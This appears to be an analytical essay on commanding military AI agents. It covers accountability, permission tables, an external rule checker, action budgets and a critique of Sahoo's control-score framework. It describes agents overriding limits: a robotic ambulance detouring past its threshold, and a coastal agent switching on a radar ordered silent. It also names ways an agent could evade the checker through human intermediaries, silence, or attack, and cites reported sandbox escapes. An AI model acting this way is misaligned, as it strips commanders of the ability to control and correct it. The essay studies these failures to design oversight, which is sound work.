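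Commanders relied on information selected by other people long before they had AI. Hepworth and colleagues observe that an AI system that only describes a situation can still influence a decision, but that the same is true of any information a person assesses. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), published by DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, calls much of the ethical anxiety about military AI misplaced. It argues that AI intensifies an old trend, in which weapons such as long-range artillery distanced the people who use force from its consequences.

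Filtering by software is not new either. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* opens with a Ukrainian intelligence captain studying a display of enemy markers, each with a threat level and a confidence score, that a computer system produced from terabytes of drone footage. Filtering alone does not remove human judgement, since this captain still exercises it, as did most generals in history, who also relied on filtered information.

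A staff still differs from an agent in important ways. A commander can ask a staff officer what she left out and why, and the officer knows that a careless answer could damage her career. After a year with the same staff, a commander also knows which of them exaggerates. An agent will also answer such questions, but a language model's account of its reasons may not match what led to the selection.

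Another difference is that copies of an agent can fail together. Nichols (2026) points out in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others, whereas many agents may run on the same model. Suppose that three command posts check each other's work, and that each staff overlooks a vital report on 5% of nights. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it on about one night in 8,000. If the staffs rely on copies of an agent that always fail together, all three will miss it on one night in 20. Copies of a language model do not always give the same answer, so the real figure would probably lie in between. In June 1980, officers came to doubt a false missile warning partly because different command posts saw different numbers. Identical agents would make such disagreement less likely.

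Some differences favour the agent. Staff officers get tired, and some hide bad news from an impatient commander, while engineers can make software log every report it receives. Davidovic's argument therefore needs narrowing. A filter undermines the commander's judgement when she has no practical way to question it, check it against another source or correct it. That can happen with a human staff, but it is more likely with an agent that works too fast for her to follow and supplies every command post.

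### Commanding an agent through intent

Some military writers accept that people cannot follow everything an agent does, and want commanders to direct it as they direct subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues, for example, would extend mission command to machines, calling this "meaningful human command". They argue that this creates no accountability gap because a chain of people always makes the decisions that lead to a system's deployment.

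Their example is a fictional robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes the vehicle proposed and tells it to report back if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves partway through the detour, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

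Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, but the vehicle overrode its limit the first time the limit mattered. If the detour had exposed the vehicle to an enemy drone, the commander might have called it disobedience. On the coast, an agent that lost contact with the watch officer could likewise decide that protecting the port mattered more than keeping the radar silent. The commander might disagree when she found out, but the other navy would already have picked up the signal. The vehicle also drew up the list of routes, so Davidovic's concern about selection applies to the planning as well.

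Hepworth and colleagues also rely heavily on the story as evidence. They use it to reassess which principles of mission command apply to machines, upgrading intent, orders and initiative from "yes and no" to "yes" but leaving mutual trust at "no". They say a commander can develop confidence in a machine, but it cannot trust her in return.

Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, wants the Pentagon to organise agents under commanders, qualify them for particular missions and make humans responsible for the risk. When one agent hands a task to another, he writes, "answerability does not follow". An agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind, so the commander has to take the share of responsibility that a human subordinate would have had. Nichols's proposed trial units would each have ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology, and would keep records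 of every model version, order, tasking and human intervention.

His experience comes from running dozens of agents on computers in his basement as a hobby, and he acknowledges that nobody audits him. He would first use agents in intelligence and cyber operations and "hold the line before kinetic force". This is a sensible limit on weapons, but it starts agents in work that, according to Davidovic, largely determines whom a force attacks.

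Commanders can influence an agent by stating their intent, but an order does not oblige it as it would oblige a lieutenant, who could face a court martial. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that no command to an autonomous agent is enforceable, because the receiver may be unable or unwilling to comply. Lieutenants may also be unable or unwilling, which is partly why armies punish disobedience. Commanders have to limit an agent by other means, such as disconnecting a tool or switching the agent off. Those limits bind the agent, and stated intent can guide it within them, but only people can have an obligation to obey.

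According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australian defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function and forbids transferring accountability to a technology. Officers must document each delegation. The paper also cites a legal rule that a delegate cannot delegate further without authority. Hepworth and colleagues, who draw on Australian doctrine, would let a machine divide its mission and pass the parts to other machines. Under the rule on delegation, a person would first have to authorise the machine to do this.

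### Who takes the blame

Holding people responsible for a risk is fair only if they could have done something about it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

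One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped sounding the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors, although Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on this model because of icing and this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish adds that US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, even though pilots now share control with software.

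Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed a computer error. Investigators had spent months on the problem before the public heard of it, and the technicians' only sign of a malfunction was patients' reports of pain. Elish thinks crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. The operators in her main examples could see that something was wrong but lacked the information, authority or preparation to fix it. She is writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability.

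The watch officer who approved the alert is in a similar position. If the neighbouring navy responds by issuing its own alert, investigators will find the officer's approval in the log within minutes, but may take weeks to discover the missing transponder signal. Refusing would also carry a risk. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, the columnist Joey Gagnard asks what should happen to a commander who ignores the AI and is then defeated, and warns that punishing that commander would encourage others to follow the software blindly. Officers who expect more blame for overruling an agent than for agreeing with it will tend to approve its requests, even those they doubt.

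Nichols wants no one to be able to escape responsibility by blaming their agents. That is a reasonable demand to make of a commander who chose to field an agent and knew its limits. The watch officer, however, inherited the agent and is not trying to escape responsibility. A commander whose superiors ordered her to adopt it could also be blamed for a system she had little power to change.

### What the decision is for

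Whether the officer's approval is enough also depends on why anyone wanted it. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, lists five purposes. One is to give people a say in decisions that affect them, such as parole, and it has little bearing on the coast. The other four call for different arrangements:

- **Safety** is an empirical matter, so people should be wherever they make the system work better.
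- **Responsibility** requires a clear assignment to someone who knows enough to form a justified belief about what the system will do.
- **Dignity**, on most accounts, requires a person to be the final link before the system kills anyone.
- **Institutional stability** may require only the appearance of control, if its purpose is to maintain public trust.

The table applies these purposes to three decisions on the coast.

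| Purpose | Moving a drone | Raising an alert | Releasing weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No approval if the agent chooses well and a delay could lose the contact | Approval if it prevents enough false alerts to justify the delay | Approval where people judge targets better; perhaps none against incoming missiles |
| Responsibility | A named officer answers for the drone's tasking as a whole | A named officer sets the conditions for an alert and understands what could trigger one | A named officer knows enough about the target to justify firing |
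| Dignity | No requirement | No requirement, since the alert itself kills nobody | A person makes any decision to kill |
| Institutional stability | Usually no requirement | Allies and rivals can see that an officer is in charge | The public can see that a person decides |

A calculation can show whether human review of alerts makes the force safer. The daily alarm described earlier gives about 100 false alerts for each real attack. Suppose an officer reviews every alert and stops 90 of the false ones, but wrongly stops one real alert in ten. The review makes the force safer unless failing to raise the alert in a real attack is more than about 900 times as harmful as a false alert. The calculation changes if the officer is slow, or if the agent's requests leave out evidence that would reveal a false alarm.

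The purposes can also conflict. Requiring an officer's approval before a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles would make responsibility clearer, but the delay might leave the ship too little time to defend itself. An officer who is there mainly to reassure the public appears to be in control, and so is the obvious person to blame when something goes wrong. Davidovic (2026) does not judge whether reassurance is a good reason for human control, but she argues that nominal involvement can also distract from measures that would reduce the danger, such as better testing.

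### When nobody decides at the end

In the debate over attacks, Davidovic's critics can point to a person who decides whether to fire, but a change of posture may involve no such person. Once the agent has switched on the radar, later approval cannot make the transmission a human decision. The first person to make a decision about it may be an officer in the neighbouring navy, who has to respond to the signal.

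The Cipher Brief gives the example of an agent moving a fleet to a safe harbour before a storm arrives. Most commanders would welcome that, but a rival who had not seen the forecast would see only an entire fleet moving without warning, and the fleet's own commander might not yet know why.

An automatic alert can also influence a later human decision. If the contact approaches a ship whose crew is already at its stations, the captain may take the alert as a sign that someone had good evidence of a threat. The captain still decides whether to fire, but the agent has supplied the information about the contact and put the captain on alert.

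Davidovic's argument is weaker in one respect when applied to posture, because most changes of posture kill nobody and some are easy to reverse. Few people would insist on a human decision each time a drone turns round. But a radar transmission or a high alert requires human judgement beforehand, in decisions specific enough to explain what happens. The commander had made such a decision when she ordered the second radar to stay silent, but nobody had cut the agent's link to that radar's controls.

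## Setting what the agent may do alone and when it must ask

The commander on the disputed coast has to decide which commands the agent may give alone and which need a person's approval. If she cut every link between the agent and her equipment, it could only give advice, but with every link open it could repeat what it did on the night of the faint contact. Armed forces already set similar limits for people. Air defence is the closest comparison, because its crews also act on uncertain radar contacts with little time to think.

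### How air defenders delegate

Rules of engagement tell forces when and how they may use force. Air defence commanders add a short instruction called weapons control status, which tells crews how sure they must be before firing. Army Study Guide, a website for American soldiers, lists three settings:

- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at any aircraft they have not positively identified as friendly.
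- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

The difference matters most for an aircraft that nobody can identify, because crews may fire at it under weapons free but not under weapons tight. The coastal agent had no comparable instruction for a contact it could not identify.

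According to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory, the authority to change the setting belongs to the area air defence commander or a qualified regional or sector commander, who may delegate it further down. The area commander sets the conditions for using delegated authority. Warnings that an attack is likely are separate from the setting, so a commander can alert crews without giving them more freedom to fire.

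American doctrine also divides the decision to attack an aircraft into three authorities, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), which a newer edition replaced in 2023. Identification authority is the right to classify an unknown contact, for example as friendly or hostile. Commit authority is the right to make units prepare, such as by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile battery to track a target. Engagement authority is the right to permit an attack. A unit that holds both commit and engagement authority must still treat firing as a separate decision. A senior commander may delegate commit authority but keep engagement authority, to prevent a junior command from accidentally escalating a conflict.

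The coastal agent treated the contact as suspicious and moved equipment in response, which is close to identifying and committing. Doctrine lets junior commands do both, which makes sense if the main danger of escalation comes from shooting. Letting them decide makes less sense when the action is a radar transmission or an alert that a nervous neighbour may notice.

Some machines, including Patriot missile batteries and warships with the Aegis combat system, already identify aircraft without human involvement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this saves work and time when many aircraft are in the air, but warn that mistakes can lead crews to attack friendly forces or civilians, or to fail to attack an enemy.

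Senior air defenders normally monitor their subordinates and step in only by exception, because no commander can control every detail of a large operation. They can do this partly because crews have rehearsed their responses. A language-model agent is less predictable, so a commander who supervises it this way needs firmer limits on what it can do between interventions.

### How Army Cyber Command is deciding

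US Army Cyber Command is working out such limits for the agents on its computer networks. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build and train agents. In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says that each agent has a work role and a job qualification record. After training for its role, the agent carries out a mission while a human watches.

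Staff meet daily to set limits, asking whether a human or an agent should answer for each risk, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). In August, Eubank said that humans were still responsible for all of the risk. Ceder reported for Military Times in October that a governance board within the command decides whether an agent may perform a task unsupervised. Humans were still in the loop for all of the agents' work, so the board does not seem to have approved any unsupervised tasks by then. MeriTalk (2026) adds that people check the agents' work daily, retrain the agents when necessary and plan to expand their autonomy gradually.

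It is good that the command decides task by task and that human review continues until the board ends it. However, the command's leaders have not said publicly what evidence the board needs, how long a permission lasts or whether retraining cancels it. They also have a strong incentive to end the review. Eubank said that an agent did in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, and much of that time saving would disappear if a person had to check all the work.

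Project Griffin will make the board's decisions harder. The Army wants its agents to respond to intruders as well as detect them, within limits that a human operator sets. The Army has not settled which responses to allow, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. An official said the Army's existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%. It is unclear from that figure how many harmless events the platform flags, which will matter more once agents act on its warnings.

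Army Cyber Command can watch an agent do the same task many times before deciding whether to trust it. The coastal commander may see only a few suspicious contacts a year, so her agent's record will be short, and a mistake with the radar is harder to reverse than wrongly disconnecting a computer. She therefore has to set the agent's limits mainly by what each action could do.

### Rating each action

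The procedure below is a proposal. It starts from the list of delegated decisions and gives each command one of four permissions:

- **Act:** the agent gives the command and logs it.
- **Act and report:** the agent gives the command and immediately tells a named officer.
- **Wait for veto:** the agent tells the officer what it intends to do, waits for a fixed time and goes ahead unless the officer stops it.
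- **Ask:** the agent does nothing until the officer approves.

Whether an agent waits for a veto or asks for approval, it contacts the officer before acting. If the officer doesn't respond, perhaps because they are asleep, an agent waiting for a veto goes ahead, while one that asked for approval does not. The agent should therefore start the veto period only after the officer has acknowledged the message, though an officer with too many messages may acknowledge one without reading it properly.

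To choose a permission, the commander's staff rate four possible effects of the command as low, medium or high:

- **Irreversibility** is low if the agent can restore the previous situation within minutes, medium if that takes longer or leaves some effect behind, and high if nobody can undo the effect that matters most.
- **Coverage lost** is low if nothing important goes unwatched, medium if an area goes unwatched while staff expect it to be empty, and high if somebody there depends on the sensor.
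- **Visibility to an opponent** is low if the opponent will probably miss the action, medium if the opponent may notice it, and high if the opponent will almost certainly notice it and could think it hostile.
- **Closeness to the use of force** is low if the action only gathers information, medium if it makes a weapon or its crew readier, and high if it activates, aims or fires a weapon.

The staff then work through these steps:

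1. Give a separate entry to each situation in which the same command would have different effects.
2. Rate the four effects. If two people disagree, use the higher rating.
3. Assign the permission. If every rating is low, the agent may act. One medium rating means act and report, and two mean wait for veto. Three medium ratings, or any high one, mean ask.
4. Work out how much time is available, and compare it with how long the officer usually takes to answer.
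5. Add an area limit, an expiry time, a named approver and a default for lost communications.
6. Have the commander sign the result, because choosing between "medium" and "high" is a judgement about which harms matter.

The third step does not add the ratings together, because a drone that stays over its lane does not make a radar signal less visible.

For the fourth step, suppose the contact is 12 nautical miles from the port and moving at 24 knots, so it will arrive in 30 minutes. The ship's crew needs five minutes to reach its stations, which leaves 25 minutes to decide on an alert. If the watch officer usually answers within two minutes, asking uses very little of that time.

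A missile that appears 25 kilometres away and travels at 300 metres a second arrives in about 83 seconds. That may leave no time to ask for approval, but an alert that takes the crew five minutes to carry out would not help either. When an action would still be useful but nobody could approve it in time, the commander should not let the agent decide by default. She can order a specific response in advance, with a precise trigger that no language model interprets, or withhold the command from the agent and accept the risk.

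### The coastal sequence with limits

For the disputed coast, suppose the commander draws an inner zone around the port and an outer zone that extends from its edge to five nautical miles short of the disputed boundary. The ratings, times and distances in this table are invented.

| Action | Ratings above low | Permission | Area limit | Expiry | Named officer | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
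| Search existing radar and transponder records | None | Act | None | End of the watch | None | Use the records it already has |
| Move the drone, with no vessel due in the lane within an hour | Coverage: medium | Act and report | Inner zone | 20 minutes away from the lane | Watch officer | Drone returns to the lane |
| Make the same move, but farther out | Coverage and visibility: medium | Wait three minutes for veto | Outer zone | 20 minutes away from the lane | Watch officer | Drone stays over the lane or returns to it |
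| Move the drone, with a vessel due in the lane within an hour | Coverage: high | Ask | Inner zone | 10 minutes away from the lane | Watch officer | Drone stays over the lane or returns to it |
| Switch on the second radar | Irreversibility and visibility: high | Ask | Port approach only | Five minutes of transmission | Commander, then her deputy | Radar stays off or switches off |
| Raise the warship's readiness one level | Irreversibility, visibility and force: medium | Ask | Home waters | One hour, unless the captain extends it | Watch officer, then the captain | Level stays unchanged; the captain decides |
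| Move the warship | Visibility: high; irreversibility and force: medium | Ask | Home waters | On reaching the approved position | Commander, then her deputy | The captain decides |
| Put the ship's gun into automatic mode | Visibility: medium; force: high | Blocked | Nowhere | Never available | None | The captain decides |

The commander has been stricter about the gun than the procedure requires. A high rating would have let the agent ask for permission, but she sees no reason to link the agent to the gun at all.

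Under these limits, the agent would first search the transponder records, which might show a fishing boat. If they did not, it could send the drone and tell the watch officer. After getting the hazy picture, it would need the commander's approval for the radar and the watch officer's approval for the alert. Either could refuse, and there would still be time to send the crew to its stations later.

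Area limits have precedents in air defence. A base commander with the necessary authority may use short-range weapons inside a base defence zone, which extends only as far as those weapons can reach. According to the Air Force advisory, an aircraft that enters the prohibited airspace over either of two American submarine bases alerts the security force there.

Approvals need expiry times because circumstances change. If the commander approves the radar at 2:10 a.m. and the contact turns away, the agent should not be able to use that approval at 4:00 a.m. Richard and colleagues recommend defined expiry conditions and a named owner for risks that testing cannot settle. Their advice is also a good reason to put a person's name and an end date on the whole table.

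When communications fail, the agent should not gain authority the way the fictional robotic ambulance did. But undoing everything is not always safe, because if the agent lowered the ship's readiness whenever it lost contact, an attacker could jam the link to make the crew stand down. The readiness level therefore stays where it is, and the captain, who is on board, decides what to do.

The commander could also have a single order, modeled on weapons hold, that reduces every permission in the table to reading records and making recommendations. She could give this order when fighting began, when diplomats were meeting, or when nobody understood what the agent was doing.

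### Enforcing the limits outside the model

A checker between the agent and the equipment enforces these limits more reliably than instructions to the agent, which are not enough on their own. The checker is an ordinary program with fixed rules and no language model. It holds the only credentials that the drone, the radar and the ship's alert system accept, so the agent can propose commands but not send them.

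The checker handles each proposal as follows:

1. It looks for the command in the table and refuses any command that is not there.
2. It compares the place, time and duration with the limits, using a clock and a shipping schedule that the agent cannot edit.
3. If the command needs approval, it looks for one from the named officer that matches the command exactly and has not expired.
4. It then sends the command, holds it until the officer responds, or refuses it. It records the result in every case.

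Suppose the agent proposes to switch on the second radar at 2:14 a.m. This requires approval, so the checker holds the command and sends a request to the commander. The agent may argue that haze has made the situation urgent, but this has no effect because the checker does not take arguments as input. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) also argues for enforcing restrictions outside the agent, where its reasoning cannot override them.

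A checker will wrongly let the drone leave the lane if a ferry is missing from the shipping schedule. The agent may also get around the checker by asking a person for help. If the agent messages a radar technician to switch on the second radar, and the technician assumes the commander has agreed, the radar will transmit without a command passing through the checker. Messages to people who control equipment should therefore need the same permission as commands.

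The checker also cannot stop an agent from staying silent about something important. A separate rule can partly solve this by sending every new contact in the inner zone straight to the watch officer's screen, so the officer learns about it even if the agent never mentions it.

An agent might also attack the checker. DefenseScoop notes that several leading AI companies have disclosed cases of agents escaping their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and hacking other organisations. The checker should therefore run on a separate computer where the agent has no account, and only people authorised by the commander should be able to change the checker's rules.

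The Army plans a similar separation for the cyber agents in Project Griffin. According to DefenseScoop, the agents will act through "policy enforcement points" such as antivirus software, in a network designed as if intruders were already inside. This will limit the agents only if the software can block their commands as well as carry them out.

Richard and colleagues include claims about such enforceable limits among the narrower claims that testers may be able to support as their methods improve. It is easier to show that a checker refuses a command than to show that a language model will never propose it.

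### Why limits on single actions fail

Even a perfect checker can allow a harmful series of commands if it evaluates each one separately. The table allows the agent to take the drone away from an empty lane for 20 minutes. Doing this four times in a row would leave the lane unwatched for 80 minutes, even though each move is within the limit.

Requiring approval does not solve this if different people approve different steps. The commander may approve using the radar, her deputy may approve moving the ship, and the watch officer may approve the higher alert. Each has a sensible reason, but within an hour the neighbouring navy detects a new radar signal, a warship leaving its berth and a crew preparing for action.

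A budget can limit the combined effect. The commander gives each action a score and sets a maximum total. Suppose that the budget for one night is 3.0, and that the agent takes these steps in order:

| Step | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Four drone moves, at 0.1 each | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Switch on the radar | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Move the ship | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Raise readiness | 1.5 | 3.4 |

A rule to pause once the total reaches 3.0 would not stop the last step, raising readiness, because the total is only 1.9 beforehand. The agent would pause at 3.4, when the crew is already at its stations. If the total had been 2.9 before that step, the same rule would have let it reach 4.4.

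The checker therefore has to add the proposed action's score to the total before sending the command. Here it would calculate 1.9 + 1.5 = 3.4, hold the command and show the commander the whole list of actions. She might still approve it, but she would know what she was adding to. Actions that an officer has approved must also count towards the total, because the neighbouring navy sees the same radar signal whoever approved the action.

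The budget should count everything the agent used in the previous 24 hours. If it reset at midnight instead, the agent could use 3.0 at 11:55 p.m. and another 3.0 at 12:05 a.m.

A single total can still give odd results. If the agent raised readiness first, then moved the ship and switched on the radar, every step would be allowed and the total would reach exactly 3.0. The checker would then block a drone move worth 0.1, the least serious action on the list. Separate budgets for lost coverage and for actions visible to an opponent would prevent this.

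Adding scores also doesn't account for actions that are worse in combination. A radar signal and a moving warship may each look routine, but together they may look like preparation for an attack. The commander could add a rule that the agent needs her personal approval to take any two of the radar, ship movement and readiness steps within an hour, however much of the budget is left.

### Reducing authority as control weakens

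The limits described so far stay the same until a person changes them. Subramanyam Sahoo, a fellow at an AI safety programme in Cambridge, proposes a framework in which an agent's authority shrinks automatically when people's control over it weakens.

It includes an "irreversibility budget", which the commander sets and can top up. Each command has a score from 0, for something fully reversible such as reading a database, to 1, for something nobody can undo. (The readiness score of 1.5 in the coastal example would be off this scale.) The agent pauses for authorisation when the total reaches the budget. That alone would be too late, as in the coastal example, but Sahoo also requires the agent to show its planned commands and how much of the budget they would use, so that the operator can step in earlier. This depends on an accurate forecast and an attentive operator, so a checker should still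 compare the projected total with the budget.

The budget supplies one of six measures of control, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Interpretation:** how closely the agent's understanding of its orders matches what the operator meant.
- **Correction:** how much the agent's behaviour changes after a correction, compared with the change the operator wanted.
- **Belief:** how closely the agent's confidence in important assessments matches the operator's, judged by the largest gap.
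- **Budget:** the share of the irreversibility budget that remains.
- **Freshness:** how recently the operator confirmed an up-to-date summary of what the agent is doing.
- **Coherence:** the share of agents in a group that respond and behave as ordered.

The overall control score equals the lowest of the six. An average could hide a serious failure, because an agent that ignored every correction might still score well on everything else. The score determines which of five levels applies:

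| Score | Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more frequent checks |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Take only reversible actions, with the budget frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Protect themselves and hold position; ask before each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Follow a preset routine, such as returning to base |

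Two other rules are relevant to the coast. An agent that misses a scheduled check with its operator may take only reversible actions until they are back in contact. An agent that notices another agent behaving strangely must tell the operator, and may not raise its own defences in response. The second rule is meant to prevent a chain reaction among agents in the same force, like the one between the two rival agents that kept raising their alert levels.

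Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. Each drone has a budget of 5.0, and the group shares a limit of 25.0. The individual budgets total 40.0, so the shared limit stops the drones from doing too much together even when each stays within its own budget.

The mission starts with a score of 0.92. At minute 23, an adversary feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones treat the data as genuine, the belief measure falls, and the score drops to 0.64. The commander then tells all the drones to disregard the target. By minute 28, two of the three have fully complied, but the third has acknowledged the order and moved only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. The score falls to 0.58, which restricts all eight drones to reversible actions.

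At minute 33, the commander resets the third drone's beliefs about the target and has it rebuild them from trusted sources. The score recovers to 0.71, then to 0.86 after a routine check at minute 45. Because the score had fallen below 0.6, the framework requires a review of the incident.

The arithmetic is inconsistent at the most important moment. The correction measure is the drone's actual change in behaviour as a share of the intended change, divided by a target. The figures for minutes 0 and 33 imply a target of 1.0, while the figure for minute 28 implies a target of 0.6:

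| Minute | Share of the correction carried out | Correction measure in the paper | Control score in the paper | Control score with a target of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 28 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 33 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Sahoo sets a pass mark of 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones, and the order at minute 28 counts as moderate. But neither pass mark gives the figures for minutes 0 and 33. A chart caption in the paper also puts the correction measure below its warning level of 0.6 at minute 28, which fits 0.40 but not 0.67.

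With a target of 1.0 throughout, the drones would still be at the restricted level at minute 28, but any further fall in the score would move them to the minimal level. The low score would also result from the drone's failure to obey, instead of from the gap between the drones' beliefs and the commander's, as in the paper's version. A target of 0.6 is also too low for this purpose, because a drone that carried out only 60% of every correction would get a perfect score.

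The overall score could not have recovered to 0.86 at minute 45 unless the commander had topped up the budget, which the scenario does not mention. The score cannot be higher than its lowest measure, and the budget measure, which only a top-up can raise, was 0.71 at minute 33.

Including the budget in the score also means that once a drone has used more than 40% of its budget, the score falls below 0.6 and the framework freezes the rest. A budget of 5.0 therefore works more like a budget of 2.0, which Sahoo may not have intended. Enforcing the budget separately and using the other five measures for the score would be simpler.

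Designers could correct these faults in the illustration. A larger problem is that the numbers are invented and Sahoo reports no test of the framework on real or simulated drones. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration and that operators might struggle with the extra work. Some measures would also be hard to obtain during a mission. The belief measure, for instance, requires an operator to state a level of confidence in each important assessment and keep it up to date.

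Sahoo also warns that an opponent could lower the score to take away the agents' authority without attacking them. In the scenario, false data and one drone that doesn't follow commands are enough to restrict all eight drones. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges. That would make the attack harder, but a commander would also have more trouble knowing what her agents may do at any moment.

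The coastal table has a similar weakness. If the neighbouring navy learned that the drone returns to the shipping lane when its link fails, it could jam the link whenever it wanted to draw the drone away from another area. The commander may reasonably accept that risk, because the alternative is to give the agent more authority when nobody can reach it.

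## Keeping the supervisor able to intervene

The commander's table of limits depends on the watch officer to read the agent's reports, veto some of its moves and approve others. These safeguards do little if the officer cannot follow what the agent is doing or respond in time. Richard and colleagues conclude from research on how people supervise machines that a supervisor needs an accurate picture of the system, the authority to intervene, enough time, and a manageable number of things to watch. An agent that retasks sensors continuously makes all of these harder to provide.

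### Seeing and stopping the agent

An accurate picture covers what the agent is doing now, what it will probably do next and where it stops being reliable. On a busy night the agent might redirect the drone and several cameras every few minutes, so what the officer last saw on the display soon goes out of date. Even a current display may not reveal a mistake. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence looks the same from outside as one that has misunderstood its orders. In both cases, the officer sees the drone turn north. If subordinate units then redirect their own sensors to match, the officer has to trace several changes back to one possibly mistaken decision.

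The officer also needs the authority to stop whatever the agent has started, and software can act in areas where the people supervising it have no authority. In May 2026 the US Air Force held MASH, a two-week trial of AI tools for battle management (directing forces during a fight). The tools were meant to handle problems that span air, space and cyber operations. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, says in Edwards (2026), *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, that Air Force battle managers have no authority to execute space or cyber effects.

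A similar gap could arise on the coast if the agent borrowed a drone from a neighbouring command, because the watch officer might have to telephone that command to have the drone turned round. An officer can have authority to halt an action without having authority to order it. The commander could therefore arrange in advance for the watch officer to be able to stop anything the agent has set in motion, including equipment the officer could not otherwise direct.

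### A time budget

Suppose the agent proposes 40 sensor changes an hour and the officer needs 90 seconds to check each one. The checks take the whole hour, so the officer has no time to answer the radio or talk to the ship's captain. At 120 changes an hour, the checks would fully occupy three officers, or one officer who spends only 30 seconds on each change. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any agent.

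Even 40 an hour is too many, because changes do not arrive at neat intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 90 seconds, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time that a change waits before the officer starts to read it:

| Changes per hour | Share of the officer's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 32 | 80% | 3 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
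| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit |

An officer who looks 80% busy on a staffing chart is therefore three minutes behind on average. If the veto period began when the agent sent its message, many periods would expire before the officer read it. Starting the clock when the officer acknowledges the message, as the coastal limits do, prevents this, but the agent then has to wait until the officer reaches its message.

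To keep the average wait at 45 seconds with 120 changes an hour, the commander would need six officers, each handling 20. Different officers would then approve different steps, so nobody may notice the combined effect of those steps.

A short veto period can remove human control altogether. If the agent waits 20 seconds and the request takes 30 seconds to read, the agent acts at least ten seconds before the officer can finish reading. The log will still record that a human on the loop had a chance to object and did not, although nobody could have made an informed objection in that time. The veto period has to be long enough to read the request, decide and send a veto. If these take 30, 20 and five seconds, the period must be at least 55 seconds.

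These averages also hide the worst moments. Richard and colleagues note that when an agent reassigns tasks continuously, its output determines how many items each officer has to monitor, whatever the size of the staff. Officers therefore have the least time to intervene when events are moving fastest. The daily check-ins that Ceder describes at Army Cyber Command suit work that can wait until the next day, but would be too slow for a contact 30 minutes from port.

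### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

An officer with enough time to intervene may still stop paying attention. Since 1990, psychologists have run experiments in which people do the same task with different degrees of automation. They consider a task more automated when the machine acts with less human involvement or takes over later stages of the work, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information.

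Together, 18 of these experiments show a trade-off. With more automation, people and machines performed better in routine conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. But people who had worked with more automation tended to do worse when it failed and they had to take over, with a correlation of −0.34 across the nine experiments that measured this. With more automation, people also tended to be less aware of what was happening, although this result was less consistent. Five of 11 experiments found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

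The trade-off looked sharpest where machines began to choose actions. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure appears to rest on only two experiments. The pattern is plausible because people have to understand a situation before choosing an action themselves, and they can skip that step when they watch a machine choose. The coastal agent chooses an action every time it decides where to send the drone.

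Applying these results to a military watch calls for caution. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and experts in only three. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such research can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because the behaviour of such systems emerges from many interacting parts. They would rather derive design principles from observation. Their objection is a good reason not to calculate a watch officer's performance from a correlation. The experiments could also understate the problem, because they studied complete breakdowns. An agent that sends a drone to the wrong place keeps working, and the officer gets no signal to take over.

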